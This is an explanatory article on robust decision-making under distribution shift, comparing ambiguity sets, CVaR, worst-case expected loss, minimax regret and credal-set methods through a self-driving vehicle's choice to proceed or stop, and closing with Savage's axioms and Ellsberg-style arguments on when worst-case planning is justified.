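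The groups matter more than the robust objective. On census data with a shift in education levels, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 8% with ordinary training, 3% with standard robust training that ignored the groups, and 56% with group DRO. But a bad choice of groups can do harm. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that some groupings lowered worst-group accuracy below the baseline. Engineers may not need to label the groups by hand. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that a newer method with estimated groups averaged 72.6% worst-group accuracy on five tabular benchmarks, compared with 71.8% for group DRO with the true groups.

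Jo and colleagues tested what happens when the data within a group changes. In their version of CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in the training images but did in the test images. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original dataset. They propose putting a Wasserstein ball around each group, with a radius proportional to 1/√n for a group with n examples, so that the smallest groups get the most protection. This raised worst-group accuracy under the shift to 72.1%, still far below the 90.4% their method achieved on the original dataset.

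### Contamination of a small fraction of cases

Sometimes engineers cannot name the groups but believe that all except a small fraction ε of deployment cases will resemble the training data. The contamination set, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964, is

U = all distributions (1 − ε)P + εR, where R can be any distribution

The contaminating cases may be of a kind that nobody has recorded. The rest must keep the distribution P exactly, so the set contains the move to 40% night driving only if ε is at least 0.37. The worst R puts all its weight on the worst outcome, which gives

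W(a, U) = (1 − ε) × R(a, P) + ε × the largest possible loss of a

Proceeding has an average-case risk of 0.5 and a largest loss of 1,000, so the vehicle should stop once ε exceeds about 0.0005, or one wholly unfamiliar case in 2,000.

If losses have no upper limit, the formula gives infinity for any ε above zero. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, solve this by confining the contamination to a bounded region that holds most of the probability. They use part of the data to choose the region's shape, such as an ellipsoid around the mean, and the rest to enlarge it until, with confidence 1 − δ, it holds at least a share 1 − γ of the true distribution. Within the region, the formula stays the same and is quick to compute. Outside it, they assume a limit on how heavy the tail of the losses can be. The name comes from the theory of imprecise probability,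 where "credal set" can mean any closed, convex set of distributions, not only a set of predictions for one input.

Chen and colleagues tested their sets on stock control with heavy-tailed demand, California house prices and online comment classification. They report better performance on new data and shorter solving times than with standard robust methods. The guarantee about the region is weaker for rare harm, because with 10,000 cases for setting the region's size and 99% confidence, their method can certify at most 98.4% of the probability. Only 0.05% of the vehicle's clear reports are missed obstacles, so if its losses were unbounded, its safety could depend on the tail assumption.

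Adding unfamiliar cases raises the worst-case risk much more than losing familiar ones. If deployment leaves out a fraction ε of the training distribution, the worst case is that the missing cases are those with the lowest losses. The expected loss is then the CVaR over the worst 1 − ε of the training distribution. With ε at 5%, this raises the risk of proceeding from 0.5 to 0.53, whereas contamination raises it to about 50.

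All these sets start from the training distribution. *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) instead considers every distribution with high enough entropy, meaning that it spreads widely over a known range of inputs. The paper proves that if a classifier can reach the same error rate on any training distribution, training on inputs spread evenly over the range gives the best worst-case guarantee. If the classifier's error rate is e on evenly spread inputs, it is at most e + √(γ/2) on any distribution whose entropy is within γ of the maximum. This set covers broad changes in the inputs but excludes a move to one narrow kind of road.

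### Shifts drawn at random

An ambiguity set doesn't record how likely each of its members is. Engineers with a record of earlier shifts can estimate how likely each kind of shift is. Suppose the vehicle has driven equally often in ten cities, and the miss rate was 0.0003 in eight of them and 0.0013 in two. If the next city is like a random draw from the same pool, the probability of a missed obstacle there is 0.8 × 0.0003 + 0.2 × 0.0013 = 0.0005. Proceeding has an average-case risk of 0.5, as before. The spread between cities doesn't change this risk, because the expected loss is proportional to p.

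This averaging is sound if past shifts are a fair sample of future ones and a low loss in one city can make up for a high loss in another. The sample size is the number of cities, however many approaches each contributes. A hazard found in one city in twenty has a 60% chance of being absent from all ten cities in the sample.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, give a model for shifts that arise from many small accidents. They divide the range of possible cases into many pieces of equal probability, multiply the probability of each piece by an independent random weight, and rescale so that the total is 1. For any quantity φ computed from a case, the average in the new environment then differs from the average under P by a random amount with

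variance ≈ s² × (variance of φ under P)

The strength of the shift, s², is the same for every φ, so engineers can estimate it from quantities they can observe without labels, such as image brightness, and apply that estimate to the loss.

*Calibrated inference* (2022) combines this variation with sampling error. For a test of n cases in one environment, the total variance is about (1/n + s²) times the variance of φ, and more data from that environment reduce only the 1/n term. If s² were 1/10,000, the vehicle's 10,000 approaches would be as informative about a new environment as 5,000 approaches without a shift, and even an unlimited number would be only as informative as 10,000 without a shift.

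Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested the approach by predicting incomes in one US state from census data for California and Puerto Rico. They chose one weight for each source so that the weighted mix of occupations matched that of the target state. As they added more data from Puerto Rico, predictions for Texas improved and then got worse, both under equal weighting and under a standard correction for covariate shift. The error stayed low with their weights. For Washington State, their method gave the Puerto Rican data almost no weight.

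The model suits some shifts much better than others. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) applies it to studies repeated at many sites, where researchers follow one protocol and depart from it only by accident. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) calls its central assumption strong. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) allows for a systematic shift followed by a random one, and expects many applications to involve both. For example, a vehicle's first winter in a snowy country is a systematic change, and we can learn little about it from variation between temperate cities.

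Rare inputs are a problem even if the model holds. The random change in the average outcome for a type of input has a typical size inversely proportional to the square root of the type's frequency. If outcomes are equally variable for both types, the change for an overturned lorry, seen once in 100,000 approaches, would typically be about 70 times as large as the change for night driving, seen once in 20.

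### Walley's objection

Peter Walley, a statistician who developed the theory of imprecise probability, objected to expressing ignorance as a probability distribution over distributions. It brings back the single precise belief it was meant to replace. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) states the identity behind the objection:

P(event) = Σ (probability that Pᵢ is correct) × Pᵢ(event)

The ten cities' rates collapsed in this way to 0.0005, and the vehicle acted as if every city had that rate. If someone has no good grounds for a precise value of p, they seem to have even weaker grounds for a precise distribution over its values. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, also rejected such second-order probabilities. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), he feared an "endless hierarchy" of them. Bayesian models with several levels are now common, however.

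Bayesians reply that the collapse is harmless, because for one decision with known losses only the average probability matters. The spread still affects how much new evidence changes the estimate. Suppose one engineer's estimate of 0.0005 rests on 5 misses in 10,000 approaches and another's on 500 in 1,000,000. If both then see 20 misses in 10,000 new approaches and pool them with the old ones, their estimates become 0.00125 and 0.00051, so only the first engineer should stop the vehicle. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) argues that a separate second-order distribution is unnecessary even for this, since the model that supplies a probability already contains the information about its accuracy.

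The reply covers how to use a distribution over shifts, but not where to get one. The engineers can estimate one roughly from ten comparable cities, but they would have to invent one for the first winter in the snow, and Walley's objection is serious in that case. But an ambiguity set also requires a precise judgement, because someone has to justify including a miss rate of 0.0014 and excluding 0.0015.

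### Shifts in directions never observed

Even a well-chosen ambiguity set may not determine the worst-case risk. Suppose that in the training data y rises by 1 whenever x rises by 1. Either x causes y or a hidden factor moves both, and the data cannot show which if nothing outside ever moved x. When outside conditions later raise x by 3, a model that predicts y from x remains correct if x causes y. If a hidden factor moves both, its predictions are 3 too high, which adds 9 to the expected squared error.

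Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this problem in a linear model with many inputs, where each training environment shifts the inputs in particular directions. For a future shift in a direction that no environment has covered, the data are compatible with many values of the worst-case risk. Kostin and colleagues add a second layer of caution:

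the largest W(a, U) over every model of the world that fits the training data

Existing robust methods are provably not optimal by this measure. In tests on gene-expression data, they fell further short of what was achievable as more of the test data came from unseen environments. A method that allowed for the ambiguity generalised better. For the vehicle, a few recordings from snowy roads could resolve this ambiguity, which adjusting the radius cannot do.

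### Look for the shift that hurts the decision

Engineers who search for the worst shift also have to choose how to measure how bad a shift is. Suppose one shift makes the vehicle's model report obstacles on 10% of approaches where there are none, while another raises missed obstacles from 0.05% to 0.15% of approaches. The false alarms reduce accuracy a hundred times as much as the extra misses, but the needless stops they cause add an expected loss of only 0.1 per approach, compared with 1 for the extra misses.

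Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, found large differences of this kind when a scarce resource is allocated. They describe an emergency room with two types of patient. One type has unpredictable outcomes but almost never needs intensive treatment. The other is easier to predict but varies widely in need. Accuracy is lowest when the room is full of the first type, but all allocations are then nearly equally good, whereas allocation is much harder with the second type.

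In experiments with US census data, Ren and colleagues simulated a programme that helps a fixed number of people predicted to have low incomes. For models trained in the usual way, the shift that was worst for accuracy caused, on average, only 14% as much decision loss as the shift that was worst for the allocation. Someone who tested only the first shift would have greatly overestimated how robust the programme was.

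### Choose a size, or find the breaking point

Gotoh and colleagues object to setting the size of a ball by a confidence level such as 95% or 99%, because the level has no connection with the losses or with performance on new data. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate size on held-out data, selects only for low average loss. Gotoh and colleagues recommend comparing each action's expected loss with its worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the loss grows as the ball expands from zero. For smooth f-divergences, the sensitivity is the standard deviation of the loss, which is about 22 for proceeding and 0 for stopping. The decision-maker then chooses how much expected loss to accept for lower sensitivity. The family of sets needs to be chosen with the same care, because different families can lead to opposite decisions, such as ordering more stock or less.

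The reverse method avoids choosing a size. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, start from the highest expected loss y that the user can tolerate and find the smallest shift that reaches it:

I(y) = the smallest KL divergence of Q from P for which the expected loss under Q is at least y

The result is the largest value of λy − log(the average of e^(λ × loss) under P) over all numbers λ, which a computer can find by searching over one variable. If losses are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the result is (y − μ)²/(2s²), so doubling the margin between the mean and the limit quadruples the shift that the system can withstand.

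The same question applies to other sets. The vehicle should stop once the risk of proceeding reaches 1, and the table shows how large each kind of shift must be to raise the risk to that level.

| Kind of shift | Size at which proceeding stops being better |
|---|---|
| More night driving, from a starting share of 5% | A share of 30% |
| Contamination by unfamiliar cases | 0.05% of cases |
| Any reweighting of outcomes | A KL divergence of 0.00019 |

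Namkoong and colleagues argue that people can judge a tolerable loss more easily than a plausible KL divergence. Like f-divergence balls, the method ignores losses that are impossible under P. As the tolerated loss rises, its estimates come to depend on the few worst cases in the data, which makes them less reliable unless very large losses are extremely rare. Someone also has to judge whether a shift of the size found is likely. The engineers can compare 30% night driving with the planned timetable, but they have nothing to compare a KL divergence of 0.00019 with.

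## Calculate what each risk criterion recommends

An ambiguity set describes what the vehicle may meet, but the engineers still need a criterion, a rule that scores each action so they can choose the one with the lowest score. The simplest criterion, expected loss, gives proceeding a score of 0.5 and stopping a score of 1, so it recommends proceeding. Four other common criteria use the same table of losses and test results, and two of them recommend stopping.

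### Value at risk

Someone who worries about bad outcomes can look at a high loss instead of the average one. The value at risk (VaR) is the loss that an action exceeds only with a chosen small probability τ:

VaR(a, τ) = the smallest number t for which the probability of a loss above t is at most τ

Suppose τ is 1%. Proceeding leads to a loss above 0 in only 0.05% of approaches, so its VaR is 0. Stopping always leads to a loss of 1, so its VaR is 1. Minimizing VaR therefore means proceeding. The answer would be the same if a collision were a million times worse, because VaR depends on how often losses exceed a threshold, not on how far they exceed it. Rockafellar and Uryasev consider this a very serious shortcoming in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), although VaR is used in financial regulation.

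VaR can also jump when τ barely changes. The VaR of proceeding is 0 if τ is 0.05% and 1,000 if τ is 0.049%. The VaR of a combined loss can also exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. If two vehicles each have an independent 0.8% chance of a collision, each has a VaR of 0 at the 1% level. The chance of at least one collision is about 1.6%, so their combined loss has a VaR of 1,000.

### CVaR as a tail average

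CVaR, the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases, is formally the average of VaR over all the smaller tail fractions:

CVaR(a, τ) = (1/τ) × the integral of VaR(a, u) over u from 0 to τ

For the vehicle, the worst 1% of 10,000 approaches is 100 approaches. If p is known to be 0.0005, these include 5 collisions with a loss of 1,000 each and 95 uneventful approaches with a loss of 0, so the CVaR of proceeding is 5,000/100 = 50. Stopping has a CVaR of 1, so the vehicle should stop under this criterion.

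The worst 1% includes 95 uneventful approaches because there are too few collisions to fill it. Rockafellar and Uryasev define CVaR to include only as many of these tied cases as are needed to make up the 1%. Two simpler definitions give very inaccurate values here. The average of all losses above the VaR is 1,000, and the average of all losses at or above it is 0.5, which is the expected loss.

The choice of 1% hardly matters for the vehicle. The CVaR of proceeding is 0.5/τ for any tail fraction τ of at least 0.05%, so stopping is better whenever τ is below one half. The choice of which losses to add up before computing the CVaR matters more. A fleet manager might care about the total loss over a million independent approaches. With p known to be 0.0005, the worst 1% of such totals would average about 560 collisions, or a loss of 0.56 per approach, and a manager who minimises the CVaR of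 the total would let the vehicles proceed.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also prove a formula that makes CVaR practical to minimise:

CVaR(a, τ) = the smallest value, over all numbers v, of v + (1/τ) × the average of max(loss − v, 0)

For proceeding, v = 0 gives 0 + 100 × 0.5 = 50, while v = 10 gives 10 + 100 × 0.0005 × 990 = 59.5. The VaR is always one of the values of v that minimize the expression. A computer can therefore search for the best action and the best v together, without first working out the tail for each action, but this shortcut is not available for minimizing VaR.

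### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR has a second, equivalent form, known as its dual:

CVaR(a, τ) = the largest R(a, Q) over all distributions Q that give no outcome more than 1/τ times its probability under P

*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) describes it as the expected loss under a worst-case perturbed distribution. With τ at 1%, an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 100. Raising the probability of a collision from 0.0005 to 0.05 makes the expected loss 50, as before. Gotoh and colleagues show that a greedy method finds the worst distribution when there are many possible losses. The adversary raises the probability of the largest loss to the limit, then does the same for the next largest, until the probabilities add up to 1. All smaller losses get probability zero.

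So CVaR is a worst-case risk over an ambiguity set, and we cannot tell from the formula alone whether someone fears collisions or distrusts the estimate of p. The difference is in how they choose the size of the set. The factor of 100 reflects how much the engineers care about the worst outcomes, and they would keep it even if they knew p exactly.

### Worst-case expected loss

Someone who distrusts only the estimate of p can use worst-case expected loss, W(a, U) from the first section. Over the 99% interval for p, from 0.0001 to 0.0014, this loss is 1 for stopping and 1.4 for proceeding, so the criterion favours stopping.

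Fadina, Liu and Wang (2023), in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*, treat the loss and the set of plausible distributions as two separate inputs to a measure of risk. They do this because two firms that apply the same measure to the same portfolio will usually report different figures if they model the markets differently. One of their axioms, uncertainty aversion, requires that adding a distribution to the set never lowers the measured risk. Worst-case expected loss satisfies this axiom, but averaging over the set does not, because a new distribution can lower the average. If the engineers considered only p = 0.0014, proceeding would score 1.4. If they added p = 0.0001 and averaged the two, the score would fall to 0.75 and the vehicle would proceed. Fadina and colleagues accept that a lower score can be reasonable when the new distribution makes the loss look safe.

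The engineers can also guard against both a bad outcome and a bad estimate by taking the largest CVaR over the set. For the worst 1% of approaches, this is 1,000 × 0.0014/0.01 = 140 for proceeding and 1 for stopping.

### Minimax regret

Worst-case expected loss takes no account of what caution costs when the road is safe. Minimax regret does, by comparing each action with the best one available:

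regret(a, P) = R(a, P) − the smallest R(b, P) over all available actions b

The rule picks the action whose largest regret over U is smallest. If p is 0.0014, stopping is best and proceeding has a regret of 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. If p is 0.0001, proceeding is best and stopping has a regret of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The largest regret is 0.4 for proceeding and 0.9 for stopping, so the vehicle should proceed.

Suppose that in fog the engineers can say only that p lies between 0.0001 and 0.004. The largest regret is then 4 − 1 = 3 for proceeding and still 0.9 for stopping, so minimizing the largest regret means the vehicle should stop. With only these two actions, this rule is equivalent to using the midpoint of the interval as the estimate of p. The midpoint is 0.00075 in the original case, below the threshold of 0.001, and 0.00205 in fog, above it. Worst-case expected loss uses the top of the interval instead.

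With more actions, minimax regret often picks a compromise. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, imagine a robot that falls downstairs while delivering cupcakes and has broken either one or ten of them. These are the payoffs, where higher is better:

| | One broken | Ten broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back for more | 0 | 0 |
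| Check, then decide | 5,001 | −4,999 |

Going back has the best worst-case payoff. But it has a regret of 10,000 if only one cupcake is broken, and continuing has the same regret if ten are broken. Checking has a regret of 4,999 in either case, so the robot checks if it uses minimax regret.

The rule requires a definition of the best action. Halpern and Leung compare each action with the one that would have been best given the actual outcome, then average over outcomes. Under this definition, proceeding has a regret of 999 if there is an obstacle, and stopping has a regret of 1 if there is none. The largest expected regret over the interval is 1.40 for proceeding and 1.00 for stopping, so the vehicle should stop. The definition used above compares the vehicle only with someone who knows p. This seems fairer, because knowing p would not reveal whether this particular road is blocked.

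The engineers must also list every available action, since regret depends on the alternatives. Suppose the vehicle could also stop and call a crew, with a loss of 1.1 if the road is clear and −500 if there is an obstacle, because removing the obstacle protects other drivers. If p is 0.0014, calling the crew has an expected loss of 0.40, which raises the regret of proceeding to 1.00. The largest regrets are then 1.00 for proceeding, 0.95 for calling the crew and 0.90 for stopping. Adding the option to call a crew therefore changes the decision from proceeding to stopping, even though that option is not chosen.

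### Which kind of caution fades with more data

The table compares the scores after the original test with those after the longer test of 1,000,000 approaches. Each cell gives the score for proceeding, the score for stopping and the better action.

| Criterion | 10,000 approaches | 1,000,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.5 against 1: proceed | 0.5 against 1: proceed |
| VaR, worst 1% | 0 against 1: proceed | 0 against 1: proceed |
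| CVaR, worst 1% | 50 against 1: stop | 50 against 1: stop |
| Worst-case expected loss | 1.4 against 1: stop | 0.56 against 1: proceed |
| Largest regret | 0.4 against 0.9: proceed | 0 against 0.56: proceed |
| Worst-case CVaR, worst 1% | 140 against 1: stop | 56 against 1: stop |

Aversion to unknown probabilities loses its effect as i.i.d. data accumulate, but aversion to bad outcomes, which is set separately, does not. Someone who minimises CVaR per approach still stops after a longer test, because the extra data do not make a collision any less bad.

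Gotoh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Bayesian models. Errors in the posterior matter in proportion to the standard deviation of the expected loss across plausible values of p. For proceeding, learning shrinks this standard deviation from about 0.2 after 10,000 approaches to 0.02 after a million. Errors in the distribution of outcomes for a given p matter in proportion to the standard deviation of the loss, which is about 22 in both cases, so learning does not remove the sensitivity to these errors.

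Halpern and Leung propose a rule that gradually becomes less cautious. It multiplies each regret by the relative likelihood of the distribution, which is the probability the distribution gives the observed data divided by the highest probability any distribution in the set gives them. Five misses in 10,000 approaches are only about 2% as likely if p is 0.0014 as if p is 0.0005, so the top of the interval gets a weight of about 0.02. With their definition of regret, the largest weighted regret is 0.55 for proceeding and 1.00 for stopping, so weighting changes the decision from stopping to proceeding. As data accumulate, the weights concentrate on the distribution closest to the true one, and the rule comes to minimise expected loss.

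All of this requires the data to come from a fixed distribution. Halpern and Leung warn against using their updating method if the distribution changes from one observation to the next.

### A rule with a parameter for each aversion

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of caution in a single rule with two parameters, τ and α. The first, τ, is the tail fraction in CVaR. For each input, the credal set contains every distribution whose relative likelihood is at least α, so a lower α gives a larger set. For the vehicle's original test, an α of 0.02 would reproduce the interval from 0.0001 to 0.0014 almost exactly.

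CVaR is awkward for a model that handles inputs one at a time, because whether a loss belongs to the worst 1% depends on all the other losses. The formula with v solves this. Once v is fixed, only the part of each loss above v counts, and the model can treat each input separately. It chooses the action with the smallest value of

the largest average of max(ℓ(a, y) − v, 0) over all distributions in the credal set for x

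Löhr and colleagues choose v using held-out data. They apply the rule with a range of values and keep the one that minimizes v + (1/τ) × the average excess loss. The held-out data come from before the shift, so the threshold v does not adapt to new conditions, although the credal sets can.

Extreme values of the two parameters give familiar criteria:

| τ | α | What the rule minimises |
|---|---|---|
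| 1 | 1 | Expected loss under the best-fitting distribution |
| Below 1 | 1 | CVaR under that distribution |
| 1 | Below 1 | Worst-case expected loss over the credal set (robust Bayes) |
| Near 0 | Below 1 | The largest loss among outcomes that the credal set allows |
| Any value | Near 0 | The largest loss among all outcomes (Wald's minimax) |

For a classifier, the "action" can be the probability prediction itself. Löhr and colleagues mostly use the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. They prove that, under mild conditions, the prediction that minimises the CVaR of this loss differs from the true probabilities, even when these are known. If the true probabilities are 80% and 20% and v is 0.5, the best prediction is about 61% and 39%. At about 61%, the loss on the likelier class equals v, and lowering it further brings no benefit,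 so the remaining probability goes to the other class. A user should therefore not read these outputs as estimates of the true probabilities or reuse them for a decision with different losses.

### How the credal set widens where data are sparse

Löhr and colleagues build the credal set from an ordinary trained network. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar images should have similar values. For a new image x, the method gives each nearby training image a weight between 0 and 1 according to how close its embedding is. The sum of the weights is the evidence e(x), and each class's share of it gives a local estimate p̂ of the probabilities. The credal set starts from the ball

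all distributions p for which the KL divergence of p̂ from p is at most log(1/α)/e(x)

and the method then takes the lowest and highest probability of each class within it. With little evidence nearby, the radius is large. Suppose α is 0.95 and all the nearby training images belong to one class. The highest plausible probability of any other class is then 1 − 0.95^(1/e), which is 0.5% if the evidence is 10, 40% if it is 0.1 and 99% if it is 0.01.

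They tested this on small images of blood cells, which they corrupted with increasing severity. As accuracy fell, their credal sets grew much larger. The sets from earlier methods, most of which rely on disagreement between several networks trained on the same data, barely grew. The difference was larger for unrelated images. When they paired a breast scan with a blood-cell image, a network trained on blood cells with their method was less certain about the breast scan in 98% of pairs, compared with under 10% for each of the six earlier methods. On everyday photographs the advantage was small, about 93% against 92% on one of the harder comparisons.

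The method depends on the embeddings. If the network maps an unfamiliar hazard close to familiar clear roads, the evidence will be high and the credal set narrow. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and they have no formal guarantee that the set contains the true distribution.

### Tail loss and mean loss on medical images

In their main test of the full rule, Löhr and colleagues used microscope images of tissue with five levels of corruption. They compared their method with networks trained directly to minimise CVaR and with the same rule applied to an ensemble's credal sets. Their method matched or beat both on CVaR at every level of corruption, whether the tail was the worst 1%, 5% or 20% of cases. Its mean loss was slightly higher with little or no corruption, but lower with severe corruption because confident mistakes had become common enough to dominate the average.

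A low CVaR does not by itself show that a model is useful, because a model that gives every class the same probability for every image also achieves one, despite a high mean loss. The rule approaches this useless prediction as α falls to zero. With α set to 1, it had the lowest mean loss on clean images, but its losses rose as the corruption worsened. The log-loss also favours cautious methods because it has no upper limit. With the Brier score, which never exceeds 2, the advantage of cautious methods no longer grew much with the severity of the shift.

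A simulated hospital triage shows how the rule affects decisions. Each patient is healthy, has flu or has sepsis, and the hospital can send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The loss is 20 for sending a patient with sepsis home and 8 for admitting a healthy patient to intensive care. One group of sepsis patients has unusual symptoms, and the training data include only about 6 of them. Minimising expected loss under the point estimate gave a CVaR of 10.2 and a mean loss of 1.63. The new method reduced the CVaR to 6.7 and raised the mean loss to 1.97. Applying the rule to the point estimate, or to an ensemble's credal sets, also reduced the CVaR, but the mean loss was about three times as high because nearly everyone was sent to intensive care.

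With 30 of the unusual patients in the training data instead of 6, the advantage mostly disappeared. The CVaR was 7.4 for minimising expected cost, 6.49 for the new method and 6.36 for the rule with an ensemble. The researchers designed the simulation to contain the gap that their method handles well, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of how often it would help in a real hospital.

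### The driving task

In the last experiment, a car plans a route across a grid from a fixed set of past observations. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of trips end in a crash. The detour takes 26 steps and is safe. The expected reward, including penalties for steps and crashes, is 20.4 for the short route and 14 for the detour. The car has seen each ordinary cell 1,000 times but each hazard cell only k times, with k between 1 and 50.

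An agent that maximised expected reward under the point estimates nearly always took the short route, which is the right choice by its own criterion. A second agent minimised the CVaR of the worst 10% of trips, also under the point estimates. It drove into the hazard whenever the data contained no crash there, because it estimated the chance of a crash as zero. In its dual form, CVaR multiplies the estimated probability of a bad outcome by at most 1/τ, which is ten here, so an estimate of zero stays zero. This can easily happen, since a cell seen eight times has a 43% chance of showing no crash.

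The third agent used the full rule, with α at 0.15, and never crashed. For a cell with no recorded crash, the highest plausible crash probability was 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty, so the agent avoided the hazard while it was unfamiliar. Once the data showed that the probability was near 10%, CVaR kept the agent on the detour. An agent with the credal set but no aversion to bad outcomes would eventually switch to the short route, which has the higher expected reward even with a known 10% chance of crashing per cell.

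The results were similar on a larger map, where each hazard cell had a 1.2% chance of a crash. The CVaR agent with point estimates always took the shortcut with up to 67 observations per hazard cell, took it in 73% of runs with 90, and was safe only with 167 or more. The agent with the full rule took the detour from the first observation.

On the small map, the cautious agent gave up 6.4 of the 20.4 points of expected reward, or almost a third, but on the larger map it gave up only about 3%. It also needed a well-tested alternative route. The worst-case chance of a crash on the small map's detour was 4.6% with 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell. With only 20, it would have been about 91%, and the agent would have had no route it could treat as safe.

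## Decide whether planning for the worst case is justified

The cautious agent gave up expected reward for safety. Whether this is worth doing depends on what counts as a rational choice, which philosophers and economists have argued about since the 1950s. They mainly disagree about whether a rational person may do anything other than minimise expected loss.

### Savage's axioms and the case for averaging

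In 1954 Leonard Savage set out axioms for rational choice. They require, among other things, that a person can compare any two actions, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two actions have the same result whenever some event occurs, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it does not occur. Suppose a traffic light may turn red just before the vehicle has to choose between proceeding and stopping, and that if it does, the vehicle waits at the light either way. The choice should then not depend on how long the light would stay red.

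Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms acts as if minimising expected loss under a single probability distribution. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, explains that one of those axioms, the sure-thing principle, also underlies two properties that make planning easier. Consequentialism means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. Dynamic consistency means that the plan that looked best at the start still looks best when new information arrives. Engineers rely on both when they work out a long plan backwards from its last step.

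People who favour averaging agree that catastrophes call for caution, but like Lam they put it in the loss. With p at 0.0005, proceeding is worse than stopping if a collision is more than 2,000 times as bad as a stop. Using the top of the 99% interval, 0.0014, has the same effect as keeping the estimate of 0.0005 and counting a collision as 2,800 stops instead of 1,000. After the longer test of a million approaches, the top of the interval is 0.00056, which is equivalent to counting a collision as only 1,120 stops. An averager would call this a confusion, because more testing shows how often collisions happen and doesn't make them less bad. On this view, the engineers should decide once how bad a collision is and use the data only for the probability.

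This argument is convincing if the data support a fairly precise estimate of p. But the larger the loss, the more the decision depends on very small probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that violate Savage's axioms but seem reasonable to many people. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give a version with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B contains black and red balls in an unknown mix. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. People tend to have no favourite colour, but they would rather bet on urn A. No probability distribution fits these choices, because preferring urn A for a bet on either colour implies that the chance of that colour in urn B is below one half, and the two chances have to add up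 to 1.

Another version has one urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. The table shows the prize for each colour and the lowest expected prize over all possible mixes.

| Bet | Black ball | Red ball | Yellow ball | Lowest expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
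| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Many people prefer a bet on "black" to one on "red", and a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow". Within each pair, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet they choose. By the sure-thing principle, they should ignore yellow, so someone who prefers "black" in the first pair should prefer "black or yellow" in the second.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule explains both choices. The rule is to choose the action whose lowest expected payoff over a set of distributions is highest. When the payoffs are losses, this means minimising worst-case expected loss.

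Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule by weakening the independence axiom, which requires anyone who prefers f to g also to prefer a coin flip between f and any third option h to a coin flip between g and h. They require this only when h has the same result in every state of the world, because mixing with other options can provide a hedge. In the two-urn version, a bet on black and a bet on red from urn B are equally attractive. A coin flip between them wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so it is as good as a bet on urn A. Full independence would make the coin flip no better than either bet. A further axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either.

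They add a few standard axioms and prove that a person who satisfies all the axioms acts as if they had a set of distributions and planned for the worst one. The worst-case rule therefore has the same kind of foundation as averaging. In this theorem the person's choices determine the set, much as they determine a single distribution in Savage's theorem, so the axioms give no reason to prefer a particular set, such as a 99% interval.

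### When a precise probability would be arbitrary

Satisfying Savage's axioms does not make someone's beliefs sensible. The engineer who considered only two values of p could have satisfied every axiom while becoming almost certain of a wrong value. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that without information, any choice of a prior (the probabilities held before seeing the data) is arbitrary. They think admitting this is more rational than pretending to have a well-founded prior. In their view, rationality requires a compromise between coherence and justification.

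Suppose the vehicle has made only 200 approaches in snow, with no missed obstacles. An engineer who pools these with the original 10,000 approaches estimates p at about 0.0005 and has the vehicle proceed. A colleague who thinks snow is too different uses only the snow data, treats every value of p as equally likely beforehand, and estimates p at about 0.005, which means the vehicle should stop. Both engineers minimise expected loss, and the 200 approaches are not enough to show which prior is right. The 99% interval from the snow data alone extends to about 0.026, so under the worst-case rule the vehicle stops.

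Gilboa and colleagues also find Savage's axioms more compelling when the possible states of the world arise naturally than when an analyst has to construct them. Whether there is an obstacle ahead naturally gives two states, but an analyst would have to construct a list of all the ways a first winter might differ from past driving. Savage thought it would be "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside what he called small worlds.

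### Two foundations for caution

The philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two possible justifications for worst-case reasoning. One is ambiguity aversion, the idea that people who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, the idea that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are known.

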